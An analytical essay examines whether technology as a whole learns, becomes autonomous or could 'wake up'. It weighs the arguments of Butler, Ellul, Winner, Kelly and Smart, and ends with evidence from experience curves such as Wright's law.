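# Is technology a learning system that will become autonomous and intelligent?

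## What the claim says and how it differs from ordinary technological progress

Some futurists and philosophers claim that technology as a whole learns, becomes more intelligent over time, depends less and less on people, and will eventually "wake up". By technology as a whole, they mean all tools, machines, software and technical know-how, taken as one connected system. This claim is stronger than the everyday view that technology is a stock of tools that people make, use and improve. Kevin Kelly, the American writer who helped found the magazine *Wired*, calls the connected system the "technium". The novelist Samuel Butler played with the idea in the 1860s, and Kelly and the futurist John Smart are its best-known recent defenders. Its critics include the political theorist Langdon Winner, who accepts part of it, and the rhetorician Dale Carrico, who rejects almost all of it.

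Defenders of the idea tend to run several claims together. IETI's *Who We Are*, a profile of Smart, explains the term "computational autonomy" as "human-independent machine and infrastructure learning", which packs learning and independence into one phrase. The idea is easier to judge in pieces:

1. Technology learns. It changes in response to the results of what it does, and does better later because of that.
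2. Technology is becoming autonomous. People matter less and less to where it goes, or to whether it keeps going at all.
3. Technology will wake up. At some point it will become intelligent, or purposeful, or conscious, in its own right.

None of the three claims about technology (that it learns, that it will become autonomous, and that it will become intelligent) follows from the others. The human immune system learns, since it responds faster to a virus it has met before, but nobody expects it to become intelligent. Rust spreads through a bridge without anyone directing it, but it doesn't learn. So a graph showing rapid improvement in a technology may support the claim about learning, but it isn't evidence for autonomy or intelligence.

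### Who learned when the loom got better?

Suppose a handloom weaver notices that threads keep snapping near the left edge of the cloth. She hangs a lighter weight on the threads, but this makes the cloth slack. She goes back to the old weight and sands the wooden guide the threads run through, and the snapping stops. She tells the carpenter who builds the village's looms, and the next ten looms have smooth guides.

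This is ordinary technological progress, in which people learn and make better tools as a result. The weaver learned, and then the carpenter, but the loom did not, because nothing in it detected the snapped threads or compared one guide with another. If people had abandoned it, it would have worn out with the rough guide still in place.

What the weaver and the carpenter learned is now partly in their heads and partly in the guide. A carpenter from another town can buy one of the new looms, copy it piece by piece, and get the benefit without ever hearing about the snapped threads. If the weaver and the first carpenter die, the copies will go on breaking fewer threads. The larger claim builds on the fact that tools can hold knowledge their users may lack. But a tool can hold knowledge without learning, just as a cookbook holds recipes without improving them.

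The larger system of every loom, weaver, carpenter and cloth buyer in the county clearly does learn, because it tries variants, finds out which ones work, and keeps them. The historian David Landes, whom Kelly quotes in the Technium blog essay *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, traced a similar process through the industrial revolution. Textile machinery created a demand for energy, and so for coal and steam engines. The engines and machines needed iron, which required more coal. The need to move these goods helped to produce the railway and the steamship, which required still more iron. No one planned the sequence, but each step depended on people, such as a mill owner ordering an engine or an engineer redesigning one, and whatever learning took place happened through them.

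The claim's significance therefore depends largely on whether "technology" includes people. If it does, "technology learns" is true but fairly unsurprising, since it means that industrial civilisation learns. The claim goes beyond ordinary technological progress only if people are excluded, and that more striking version needs its own evidence. Kelly has used both definitions. Kelly (2008), in *humans are the sex organs of technology*, described people as technology's parents, whom it needs for now. Kelly (2014), in *Technium Unbound*, counted six billion human minds among the components of a planetary superorganism, along with phones and transistors.

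Carrico objects to the word "learning". Smart's first "law of technology" is that "Technology learns ten million times faster than you do." In a 2006 critique hosted on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Carrico points out that Smart drops "learning" when he explains the law and refers instead to "evolutionary development" and "rates of computational change". The figure of ten million compares how fast machines communicate, compute and replicate with how fast genetic systems do. Carrico is right that greater speed is different from learning, since a processor that runs twice as fast has not learned anything and will still make the same mistakes.

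### What counts as a learning system

*Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) takes its definition of a learning system from machine learning, where it means a system that improves its performance at some task with experience. This definition suits the paper's subject, biological evolution, because it doesn't require a mind or intention.

Evolution is the obvious comparison for technology, since both produce intricate, well-fitted things with nobody in overall charge. Leong, Imaizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes*, describe evolution as trial and error without intention. Mutations produce variants, some of them lethal, and the ones that reproduce well spread. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, think evolution resembles learning more deeply than this. Learning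 theory explains how small adjustments in response to reward or punishment can add up to knowledge of past experience that guides later behaviour, and they think new formal results tie evolution to the same principles.

Technology would need at least three features to count as a learning system: variation (different versions of a thing), feedback (the results of using each version affect which ones survive) and memory (something that carries the effect into the next round). The county's loom trade has all three, while a single loom has at most memory.

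Even plain trial and error meets that standard, though. Watson and colleagues set a higher one by distinguishing learning from simple optimisation. Optimisation adjusts a solution directly, whereas learning adjusts a *model* of what good solutions have in common, and that model can then produce solutions to new problems.

Watson (2016), in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, illustrates the difference with legs. If an animal's forelimbs and hindlimbs vary independently, growing taller takes separate changes to each. An animal with long front legs and short back ones may be worse off than before, so selection eliminates this intermediate stage. But if past evolution has linked the genes so that all the limbs lengthen together, one mutation can make the animal taller. The network of genes then encodes a general fact about bodies, that legs should match, and later evolution goes faster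 because of it. Computer models by Watson's group indicate that natural selection changes the connections between genes in the direction that raises fitness, much as training changes a neural network's connections in the direction that raises reward.

None of this involves foresight. *How evolution learns to generalise* says that learning systems cannot see into the future either. They make useful predictions when new cases share structure with old ones, and fail when that structure changes. Leong and colleagues compare ground-nesting birds, which are well suited to their habitat until a rare flood washes out the nests, to a machine-learning model that has "overfitted", meaning it fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

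The village carpenter who ends up with a better guide has optimised it, but has learned in the stronger sense only if they also come away with a rule, such as "smooth whatever the thread rubs against", and apply it to a spinning frame. That rule is in the carpenter's head. For technology to learn this way without people, the technology itself would have to contain something like the rule, perhaps in a stock of standard parts that combine well into machines nobody has built yet, or in a program that gets better at designing things.

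Technology as a whole faces a further obstacle. Natural selection works on populations, in which some members leave more descendants than others, but as Kelly notes, there is only one technium on Earth. No badly organised rivals have died out while it survived. Ecologists have the same difficulty with ecosystems. Watson and colleagues report the conventional answer that nothing can organise a system to serve a function unless selection acts on the system as a whole.

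They also think this answer is wrong, for a reason that comes from neural networks. In Hebbian learning, the connection between two units grows stronger whenever both are active at the same time. This rule is local and uses no measure of how well the whole network performs, yet the network learns to store and recall patterns. Watson and colleagues argue that species that flourish together can evolve closer ties in an equivalent way, giving an ecosystem a memory that was not selected for. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) goes further, arguing that some networks can adapt without natural selection, and that selection may sometimes only preserve what those networks found.

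If that holds for ecosystems, it could hold for a web of technologies, and the lack of rival techniums would not rule it out. But unlike learning from reward, which strengthens good combinations, Hebbian learning strengthens frequent ones, whether or not they are good. Technology certainly shows the Hebbian kind. Kelly's example is the American electrical system, which set its standard voltages and frequencies by 1900 and has kept them since, so everything built later has had to fit them. A system can preserve past choices in this way without getting better at anything. Biologists still disagree about whether evolution systematically improves its own ability to evolve, so applying that idea to technology means relying on an unsettled claim.

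### Three meanings of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" covers three conditions that have little to do with one another.

Winner was interested in whether technology is *uncontrolled*, meaning that no person or group decides its overall course. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes his 1977 book, which replaces the old political question "Who governs?" with "What governs?" Winner asked whether an advanced technological society is governed by requirements that hold no matter who is officially in power, and his answer was a qualified yes. According to the encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology*, he believed that technology was drifting out of control because people had let it, and he called it only "semiautonomous", without a life of its own.

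Technology is *self-sufficient* if it can keep running and reproduce without people. Kelly, who defends the claim, wrote in 2008 that no technology could yet reproduce or sustain itself autonomously, but predicted that this would change.

And it is *self-directed* if it pursues goals that nobody gave it. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler tries to work out what that would take. He starts from an account by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence. On her account, a system is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped its inner workings, the more those workings arise from within instead of from an outside design, and the more it can examine and change them. Wheeler finds this useful but too weak, because he thinks a fully autonomous agent must also be able to form its own plan of life and revise it as evidence comes in.

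A market shows that something can be uncontrolled without being independent of people or having goals. Nobody runs the world wheat market, and its price can move against the wishes of nearly everyone who farms, mills or trades wheat. Yet it has no goals, and it would stop if people stopped trading. Wheeler's general point is that self-organisation, in which order arises from many parts that each follow local rules, is not enough to make something an agent, because it also occurs in bird flocks, slime moulds and certain chemical reactions. This is awkward for Kelly, who names self-organisation as the most important source of autonomy in technology. Self-organisation may well explain how technology becomes uncontrolled, but it takes another argument to show that technology has an agenda.

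Other combinations are possible. A dandelion in an abandoned car park needs no gardener but has no plan for its life. A patient on a ventilator has many goals but would die within minutes if the staff left. In everyday phrases such as "autonomous drone", the word means only that the machine works unsupervised for a while. Other people built the drone, charged it and chose where it should go, so it meets none of the three conditions, yet it still counts as autonomous under Kelly's test. *Book Notes* (2012), a set of extracts from Kelly's book *What Technology Wants*, lists five marks of autonomy: self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance, control over one's goals, and self-improvement. Kelly counts a thing as autonomous if it shows *any* of them, so a self-cleaning oven arguably qualifies, though he grants that no technical system shows all five.

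### Three meanings of "wake up"

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did much to popularize the phrase "wake up" when he wrote in 1993 that large computer networks might "wake up." The phrase can mean reaching general intelligence (the ability to handle nearly any intellectual task a person can), becoming self-directed, or becoming conscious, in the sense of having experiences.

General intelligence, self-direction and consciousness can also exist separately. A mouse is very probably conscious and has aims of its own, but it lacks general intelligence. A program that can draft a contract and prove a theorem, but only when asked, may be close to general intelligence without being self-directed. Wheeler leaves open whether a being needs consciousness to plan its own life. That question leads into what philosophers call the hard problem, which is to explain why any physical system is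 conscious. Outsiders can look for signs of general intelligence and self-direction in behaviour, but consciousness may leave no such signs, so the claim that technology will become conscious is the hardest version to support and also the hardest to refute.

Self-direction appears under both "autonomous" and "wake up", so a defender who establishes it should count it only once. The claim is also that technology as a whole wakes up, and a single AI system that reached general intelligence would be only one part of technology. Even recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, would begin in one industry. A defender would still have to show that the rest of technology, including mines, power stations and shipping, had become part of the same system.

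### Four questions for any case

Definitions like these are only useful if they can sort real examples, from an aircraft factory to a laboratory full of AI systems. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What gets better?
2. Where is the knowledge kept?
3. Who or what tries the variants and picks the winners?
4. Would the process go on without people?

In the loom example, cloth output improves. Two people hold the knowledge, part of which is also stored in a piece of wood. The weaver tried the options and chose among them. Improvement would stop as soon as the people left. Apart from the knowledge stored in the wood, this is ordinary technological progress.

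A cheaper or faster product is weak evidence for the claim, because ordinary progress would produce one too. Stronger evidence is a process that gets better at *finding* improvements, especially for problems it has not met before, as with the linked legs. It also matters whether a machine can use the stored knowledge directly. Drawings in an archive are stored outside anyone's head, but an engineer has to read them before they can be used.

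Trying options and choosing among them can be done separately, so both need checking. For example, a computer may test a million designs overnight and discard all but one, using a scoring rule in which engineers defined "best." That would be real evidence that technology can take over part of the learning, but not that it directs itself, since the engineers set the goal. The case for the larger claim would be far stronger if machines also set the standard without being told what to aim at.

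How far technology could go on without people can usually be measured as a length of time. Some automated processes would run for a few hours after everyone left, others until a part broke or the fuel ran out. Running also requires less autonomy than improving, which requires less than making replacement parts. Because the claim is about a trend, technology's dependence on people at any one time does not refute it. It would count heavily against the claim if that dependence persisted for decades and the time to breakdown grew no longer, or each newly automated step created new work that only people could do.

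## The arguments for the claim, from Samuel Butler to Kevin Kelly and John Smart

Samuel Butler was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Darwin's newly published *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he published an anonymous dialogue for and against Darwin's theory in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in 1862. The following June the newspaper printed another piece by Butler, signed "Cellarius", which applied the theory to machinery.

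That letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, contains much of the later case in a few pages. Butler treated the lever as the common ancestor of all machines and compared it with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day, to show that machines had changed far faster than animals and plants. He thought some machines also showed their descent through useless parts left over from an earlier design, like the rudimentary organs of animals. The watch had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. In his account, machines were selected for their usefulness to people rather than by natural selection.

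This substitution is the most solid part of the argument, but it works against Butler's conclusion that machines would succeed humanity as the dominant race. If machines survive by being useful to people, then people are the environment that machines have to fit. To get from usefulness to supremacy, Butler relied on dependence. People were spending more of their working lives tending machines, and he predicted that they would end up like horses and dogs, no longer in charge but well treated because the machines would need them for fuel, repairs and reproduction. He wavered on how long that need would last. He first wrote that reproduction would always stay in human hands, and then that machines might develop reproductive organs, since people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines".

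In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler imagined a country whose people had destroyed their advanced machines, and he devoted three chapters to *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded them to do it. Its fictional author argues that someone watching the earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball would have wrongly thought consciousness impossible there. He then says that if some behaviour that looks mechanical, such as a potato sending its shoots toward a cellar window, involves a little consciousness, engines may have a little too. If it involves none, then conscious people descended from things without consciousness, and conscious machines could do the same. This is a good argument that machine consciousness is possible, but it doesn't show that it is likely, and it applies equally to other things without consciousness, such as rivers.

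Butler also had a cleverer answer to the objection that people make machines, so machines don't reproduce. He pointed out that red clover needs the bumblebee to set seed, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He argued that the bee is part of that system, just as people are part of the reproductive system of machines. But the bee doesn't need to know how to grow clover, because the seed contains the instructions. A steam engine contains no instructions for making another, so engineers have to supply the drawings and the skill, and they usually change the design as well.

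It is unclear how seriously Butler meant the argument. He ends the 1863 letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if people find such a war impossible, that only proves they are already slaves, so no response could count against him. When reviewers took the novel's chapters on machines for an attack on Darwin, he denied it in the preface to the second edition, professing the deepest admiration for Darwin. He described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a different book, which he declined to name. Butler was the first to work the argument out at length, yet he presented it as bad reasoning. That doesn't refute it, and he evidently found it hard to leave alone, since he rewrote the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel.

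### Losing control without a rival mind

Jacques Ellul, a French theologian and social critic, made a related argument in earnest. His *La Technique* came out in 1954 and appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. Translators have struggled with the title word and sometimes settled for "technology", as the International Jacques Ellul Society notes in *Ellul and Technique*. Ellul used *technique* to mean all the methods people have refined for efficiency, including office routines and propaganda as well as machines.

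Ellul thought that technique grows by combining what already exists. According to EBSCO's article on him, it builds on earlier technical procedures, not on tradition. Ten methods make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, which suggests why such growth might speed up. Ellul also thought that people took less and less part in the process, because the more efficient method is adopted no matter who chooses. A mill owner who refuses the faster loom, for example, loses business to one who buys it. In a passage that Kelly quotes in The Technium, Ellul concluded that technique "becomes a kind of fate" and that man "is reduced to the level of catalyst".

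Somebody has to find the few useful pairs among the 4,950, so the combinations Ellul called "automatic" take a good deal of work. Efficiency also settles a choice only when people agree on what to measure. Anyone can rank two looms by yards of cloth per hour, but a faster road through a village helps drivers and disturbs people trying to sleep beside it, so the council still has to decide between them. Ellul's argument works best for factories and armies, where rivals take advantage of whoever is slower.

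Langdon Winner's 1977 book *Autonomous Technology* gives a more detailed account of how people lose control. Winner traces his interest in the subject to a December 1964 speech at the University of California, Berkeley, that urged the crowd to put their bodies on the gears of "the machine". The gears were metaphorical, since the dispute was with the university, an organisation of people that Winner says had come to define itself as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service.

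The book describes several ways in which such an arrangement can escape control. *Technological drift* is the accumulation of unintended effects. People who bought cars in the 1920s, for example, didn't intend to create suburbs. The *technological imperative* is a technology's need for other changes once people adopt it, as cars require petrol stations, licensing offices and traffic police. In *reverse adaptation*, people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have, as when they start to judge a city's streets by how well traffic flows. Complexity makes all of this harder to undo, because nobody understands the whole arrangement well enough to control it.

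Winner's account supports the claim that technology is uncontrolled, but it makes it harder to infer from the loss of control that technology has an agenda. People make every decision in the story of the car, and their reactions to one another's choices are enough to explain the loss of control, as in the wheat market.

### Kelly's technium

Kelly agrees with Ellul that technology has become autonomous, and says that Ellul's technique is what he himself means by the technium. He differs in welcoming it, since he thinks the same process is responsible for human progress. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, defines the technium broadly enough to include art, law and social institutions. An inventor can patent a technology, he writes, but the technium includes the patent system itself. His case, which he spread over the book and earlier essays, comes to roughly this:

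1. Technologies depend on one another so heavily that they form a single system. Making a hammer takes a saw to cut the handle, and making a saw takes a hammer to pound the blade.
2. This system gains autonomy from four sources: its momentum, the needs it generates, the independence that engineers design into devices, and self-organisation.
3. A system can have its own agenda even if it would die without another system.
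4. The technium behaves as if it had an agenda, because it keeps creating conditions that favour more technology.
5. So the technium has an agenda, which is to persist and grow, and it will become more autonomous as machines take over the making of machines.

Kelly compares technology's "wants" to those of a bacterium drifting toward food. He doesn't mean that its agenda is a plan, and he says he doesn't believe the technium is conscious "at this point". Still, one reviewer of *What Technology Wants* concludes that he means the title literally, or nearly so. *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind*, an essay in The Common Reader, calls Kelly's treatment of the global network as something organic his "biggest leap".

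The first premise is plainly true of modern industry, as long power cuts show. The second needs more care because the four sources support different kinds of autonomy.

The simplest argument is that technology has momentum, because large systems are hard to change and outlast their builders. The Roman aqueduct at Segovia carried drinking water for 75 generations, and Kelly adds that societies hardly ever give up a working technology without replacing it with something better. But an aqueduct lasts because stone lasts and people keep it in repair. Momentum also isn't evidence of autonomy or intelligence, since a landslide has it too.

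The second source is the demand that one technology creates for others. A mobile phone needs a charger, an earpiece and apps, and each of those needs something else. Nobody plans the sequence, so this is a real cause of drift in Winner's sense. But a phone needs a charger only in the sense that its owner needs one to keep using it. Unlike a hungry dog, which goes looking for food, an uncharged phone does nothing to find electricity. Kelly has one example that comes closer, a robot called PR2 that the Californian company Willow Garage was developing around 2009. PR2 could find a wall socket and plug itself in, and Kelly says that one robot kept "wanting" to plug in even when its batteries were full. But its programmers had designed it to look for power, and the unnecessary plugging-in was a fault in their unfinished software.

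To illustrate autonomy by design, Kelly borrows Isaac Asimov's contrast between a chipped pebble, which never leaves the hand, and a spear, which is on its own once thrown. Rice cookers that switch themselves on, self-parking cars and guided missiles are further examples. These devices do have some independence, but Kelly's argument requires technology as a whole to be autonomous, and many autonomous devices do not by themselves make an autonomous system.

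Kelly relies most on self-organisation, as when thirty thousand bees choose a new home without a leader. His evidence includes a computer model by the economist Brian Arthur, in which simple circuits combined into complicated ones. He also relies on modules, which are stable parts that can be used in many larger things, and explains their importance with a fable by the economist Herbert Simon.

The two watchmakers in the fable each build watches from 1,000 parts. Tempus adds one part at a time, and if the phone rings, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten and then joins the groups together, so an interruption costs him only the group he is working on. Simon assumed a one in a hundred chance of an interruption at each step. At that rate, Hora completes a group of ten with probability 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, while Tempus gets through all 1,000 steps with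 probability 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. Kelly gives the chance of an interruption as one in ten, at which rate Tempus would practically never finish.

That is a good explanation of why complexity builds up and seldom collapses. But Hora is a watchmaker who wants a watch and works out where to divide it. Kelly replies that in evolution and in the technium the modules emerge without a designer, and his examples of undesigned order include sand dunes, zebra stripes and pots of boiling water. None of these is an agent, and neither are Wheeler's bird flocks. Kelly also quotes the computer scientist Abbe Mowshowitz, for whom calling technology autonomous "simply means" that mechanisation lays a foundation for further development along certain lines. Winner could accept that claim, which is much weaker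 than saying that the technium has urges.

Kelly gives self-organisation a direction by appealing to "extropy", his name for a build-up of order that runs from the first atoms through living things to technology. He calls it measurable and falsifiable, but he treats reversals as statistically expected exceptions and doesn't say how many would prove him wrong. His argument also rests on a belief in inherent progress in evolution, which he concedes is unorthodox, according to the same review of *What Technology Wants*.

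The third premise answers the objection that technology can hardly have an agenda of its own if it would collapse without people. Kelly replied in 2008 that human culture would collapse without animal bodies, yet people have aims that the rest of biology lacks. A two-year-old can't survive alone either, but it has demands and soon trains its parents to meet them. This reply shows that dependence doesn't rule out an agenda, but not that technology has one. We know that toddlers want things because they have nervous systems like ours and scream when a parent takes food away. We expect them to grow up because billions of others have, but nobody has seen a technium do so.

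Kelly changed how he used the comparison to a child. In 2008 he gave a small child as an example of something autonomous though dependent. In his 2010 book he wrote that we can't call an infant autonomous if it would die without its mother, and he used infancy to make the milder point that autonomy comes in degrees.

Kelly's evidence for the fourth premise is that technology makes people richer and gives them more leisure, so they buy more technology. He says a system with its own agenda would develop exactly this strategy. Perhaps it would, but things without agendas also reinforce themselves. A forest fire dries out the trees ahead of it, which produces more fire. One reader who commented under the essay suggested replacing "technology" with "carrots" and seeing whether the argument made any less sense. This is a fair test, since farmers who profit from carrots also plant more of them.

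Kelly concedes that technology can't yet reproduce without people, whom he calls its "sex organs", much as Butler compared them to the bumblebees that pollinate clover. He expects this to change because computers already help to design computers and robots help to build robots, and he sees no reason why they should not one day do all of the work. However, a machine that can do 99 of the 100 jobs involved in making its successor still can't reproduce without people, and the last job may be much harder than the others.

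### Smart's laws, and what the ten million measures

John Smart, who runs the Acceleration Studies Foundation, states his version as laws. The first is that technology learns ten million times faster than people. The second is that humans are "selective catalysts, not controllers" of its development. The third law, which has less to do with learning or independence, is that the first generation of a technology is often dehumanising, the second is indifferent to people, and the third, with luck, makes life more humane.

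Smart's law is about "you", but he has used the ten million figure to compare machines sometimes with genes and sometimes with engineers. His usual explanation uses genetic systems. In the version in Getting Smart's *Smart Laws of Technology*, he adds in brackets that he assumes the ratio also covers the kind of learning that led to human intelligence. At Stanford in 2003, though, he seems to have applied the number to programs that try out millions of designs and keep the best. In *Understanding the Singularity*, a set of notes taken in the audience, Chou (2003) describes this process as running ten million times faster than humans.

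Replication is the only one of the three rates in that explanation (communication, computation and replication) that comes close to measuring learning. Evolution needs copies, but copying a file improves nothing unless the copies differ and something keeps the better ones. To measure learning, Smart would have to pick a task and show how much better technology gets at it per day or per attempt.

Speeding up one stage may also do little to speed up the whole process. Suppose a laboratory takes one day to design a drug on a computer and 99 days to find out whether it helps patients. A computer ten million times faster would cut the total from 100 days to just over 99.

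In an example from Chou's notes, an algorithm got a model with wings and electronic muscles flying in three hours, which allows a rough check of the factor of ten million. Ten million times three hours is about 3,400 years. Engineers took much less time than that to build an aeroplane, and natural selection took much longer to produce a bird, so the factor fits neither case.

Smart bases his second law on a distinction from biology. Identical twins grow the same organs in the same order, but their thumbprints differ. He calls the predictable part development and the unpredictable part evolution. He thinks the main stages of technology are like the organs, and result mostly from the laws of the universe and technology's own growing ability to learn, with human intent a secondary influence. He says people can't stop the broad advance, but they can "massively delay" harmful applications such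 as nuclear weapons and speed up good ones.

Smart's metaphor of people as a "selective catalyst" implies that they have more influence over technology than he grants them, and it doesn't support the idea that technology could carry on alone. A catalyst speeds up a reaction, comes out unchanged, and cannot make an impossible reaction happen, all of which fits Smart's view. But when a mixture could turn into several different products, a selective catalyst largely determines which one forms, and many reactions barely proceed without a catalyst.

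Smart based his dates for technology's independence on a series of shrinking historical periods. As Chou recorded them, the first began in 1390 and lasted 110 years, the next lasted 100, the next 90, and so on down to ten. These eleven periods add up to 660 years, so the series ends in 2050, when Smart expected technology to start repairing and directing itself. He expected an AI to claim self-awareness around 2060. The starting date and the ten-year steps determine the end date, so the only historical evidence for the series is where the boundaries between periods fall. A historian who ended the first industrial revolution in 1850 instead of Smart's 1840 would break the pattern.

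Smart's Acceleration Studies Foundation is more cautious than he is in his laws. On its website, it says that humanity "doesn't fully control" accelerating change, and that science "has yet to validate" several of the processes it believes are behind that change.

### Carrico's objections

Carrico's critique on the IEET website goes through the laws one at a time. Its objection to the word "learning" in the first law holds up well whichever version of the ten-million figure is used. Carrico doesn't think that every artefact that adapts or responds has learned something, but accepts playful uses of the word, such as the title of Stewart Brand's book *How Buildings Learn*.

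The second law bothers Carrico more. Carrico first read it as a sensible reminder that no person or group steers technology, and agrees with that, because many people are involved, they want different things, and their actions have unintended effects. But Smart then puts the universe and technology's own learning in charge, which Carrico thinks leaves out human beings and makes technological change look like a time-lapse film of a crystal growing. Carrico argues that, within the limits set by physical laws, the path of technology results from a long series of compromises between people with a stake in it, and that anyone who calls the result spontaneous is helping whoever already has power.

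Carrico's criticism is a little unfair to Smart, who leaves some room for politics if he thinks people can massively delay nuclear weapons. But Smart does treat such delays as secondary, and whether they are depends on the timescale. Whether a weapon arrives in 1950 or 2050 hardly matters over the history of the universe, but it matters a great deal to people living in 1950, and Carrico is writing about them. Carrico is also right that the third law is too loose to be a law, since Smart's examples of a dehumanising "first generation" range from civilisation to the mobile phone.

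### What Kelly and Smart could reply

Kelly and Smart can claim that technology literally learns, because learning, in the sense that Watson's group applies to evolution, needs no mind. A brain learns although none of its neurons understands anything, and Kelly points out that a beehive can remember where nectar is for longer than any single bee can. Pointing to the engineers and shoppers inside the technium therefore doesn't refute the claim, because they are components of a system that can hold knowledge no single person has. Recombination is also literal. A jet engine consists of compressors, turbines and combustion chambers, each with smaller parts inside, and some of those modules have kept the same function since the first jets.

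This is a good reply, but it supports only the version of the claim that counts people as part of technology. The hive's memory doesn't show that a hive could exist without bees. People are also unusual components because, unlike neurons, they can read about the system they belong to, dislike what they read, and campaign to change it.

The steps beyond that point rest on analogy. Kelly compares technology to a growing child to support his confidence that it will one day manage alone, and to a bacterium to explain how it can have wants. Smart bases his fixed sequence of stages on the development of an embryo. It is reasonable to start from an analogy, as Watson's group did before looking for formal results. Kelly can also cite Arthur's circuits, but he and Smart mostly offer no support beyond the analogies.

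Butler predicted that machines would domesticate people. In his latest writing, Smart (2026) argues that people are instead domesticating machines, by keeping the AI systems that work well with them and retiring the others. People are still doing the selecting, as they were in Butler's account of how machines evolve. But Smart also says that people rely more and more on AI systems to audit other AI systems. If the auditing systems came to set the standards as well as apply them, Smart would have evidence for his second law that didn't depend on the comparison with embryos.

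## Costs that fall as more is made

The experience curve is the regular fall in a product's unit cost each time total production doubles. It comes much closer to showing that technology gets better at a particular task, which Smart's figure of ten million doesn't show. Researchers have measured the curve for dozens of products, so it is probably the best evidence of steady improvement in support of the claim.

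The American engineer Theodore Wright described the curve in 1936, in a study of what aircraft cost to build. He noticed that each plane took less labour, material and overhead as total output grew. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, credits Wright's estimates with making the "20 percent learning curve" standard among engineers. The usual formula is

cost = a·x^(−b)

where x is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For a fall of 20 per cent, 2^(−b) has to equal 0.8, so b is about 0.32.

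Suppose the first plane takes 100,000 hours of labour. The second then takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. After ten doublings, the 1,024th plane takes about 10,700 hours, or 11 per cent of the original figure. Each doubling cuts the labour per plane by 20 per cent, but requires twice as many extra planes as the doubling before it. The first 20 per cent saving requires one more plane, and the tenth requires another 512.

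*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. Later researchers applied his formula to whole industries, where designs also change, so a single curve can mix the effects of faster riveting and a new kind of engine.

### How well the curve holds up

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecast with the later data. Wright's law forecast best. A general version of Moore's law, the rule of thumb about computer chips, was nearly as accurate. In this version, cost falls by a steady percentage each year, regardless of how much is made.

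The fit for individual products ranged from very good to rather poor. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between products as between formulas. The sample probably makes all the formulas look more accurate than they are, because Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data for each product, which excluded products that failed sooner.

One of the rival formulas uses only annual production, not accumulated experience. It did worse than Wright's law over short periods, which suggests that experience matters, but it wasn't much worse overall. A bigger factory can spread the cost of its buildings and machines over more units, so some of the fall in cost may not come from learning.

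Later tests gave similar results. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) found that the costs of 53 technologies tended to fall exponentially, at different rates. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than Moore's, and that their errors were usually similar in direction and size.

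Some parts of a product can get cheaper while others do not. For *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), Baumgärtner and Farmer collected about 20,000 data points on solar and onshore wind power from more than 60 countries. Since 1990, the cost of solar panels and the other costs of a solar installation have each fallen by about 12 per cent a year. Wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper a year, but the other costs of a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades of data. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar power falls to about $8 by 2050.

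Developers built many wind farms in those decades, but whatever they learned about installing them has not lowered the average cost. The experience curve is more commonly called the "learning curve", but the numbers alone don't show that learning explains it.

### Experience or the calendar

Wright's law and Moore's law perform so similarly because production usually grows at a steady rate. Suppose a product's total output doubles every two years, and its cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling. Its cost then falls 20 per cent every two years, so a graph of cost against the date looks as regular as one against output. If total output x grows as e^(gt), Wright's formula becomes a·e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues credit this point to an earlier researcher, Sahal, and found roughly exponential growth in production for almost every product they studied.

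The distinction matters for the claim that technology learns. If cost depends on output, making the product probably improves the way people make it. But if cost depends on the date, the cause may be something else, such as cheaper steel or better schools.

Falling costs can also cause output to grow, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The economist William Nordhaus built a simple model of this problem, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose producers learn nothing from making a product, but outside improvements cut its cost by 5 per cent a year. Demand would grow 5 per cent a year even at a fixed price, and each 1 per cent off the price adds another 1 per cent to sales. Output then grows by about 10 per cent a year and doubles in about seven years, during which the cost falls by about 30 per cent. A plot of cost against output would show a steep experience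 curve, even though all the savings came from outside improvements.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a case where output rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory", and battlefield needs largely determined what the factories made.

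Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling more or less continuously. If only the size of the monthly run mattered, the hours should have risen when production dropped.

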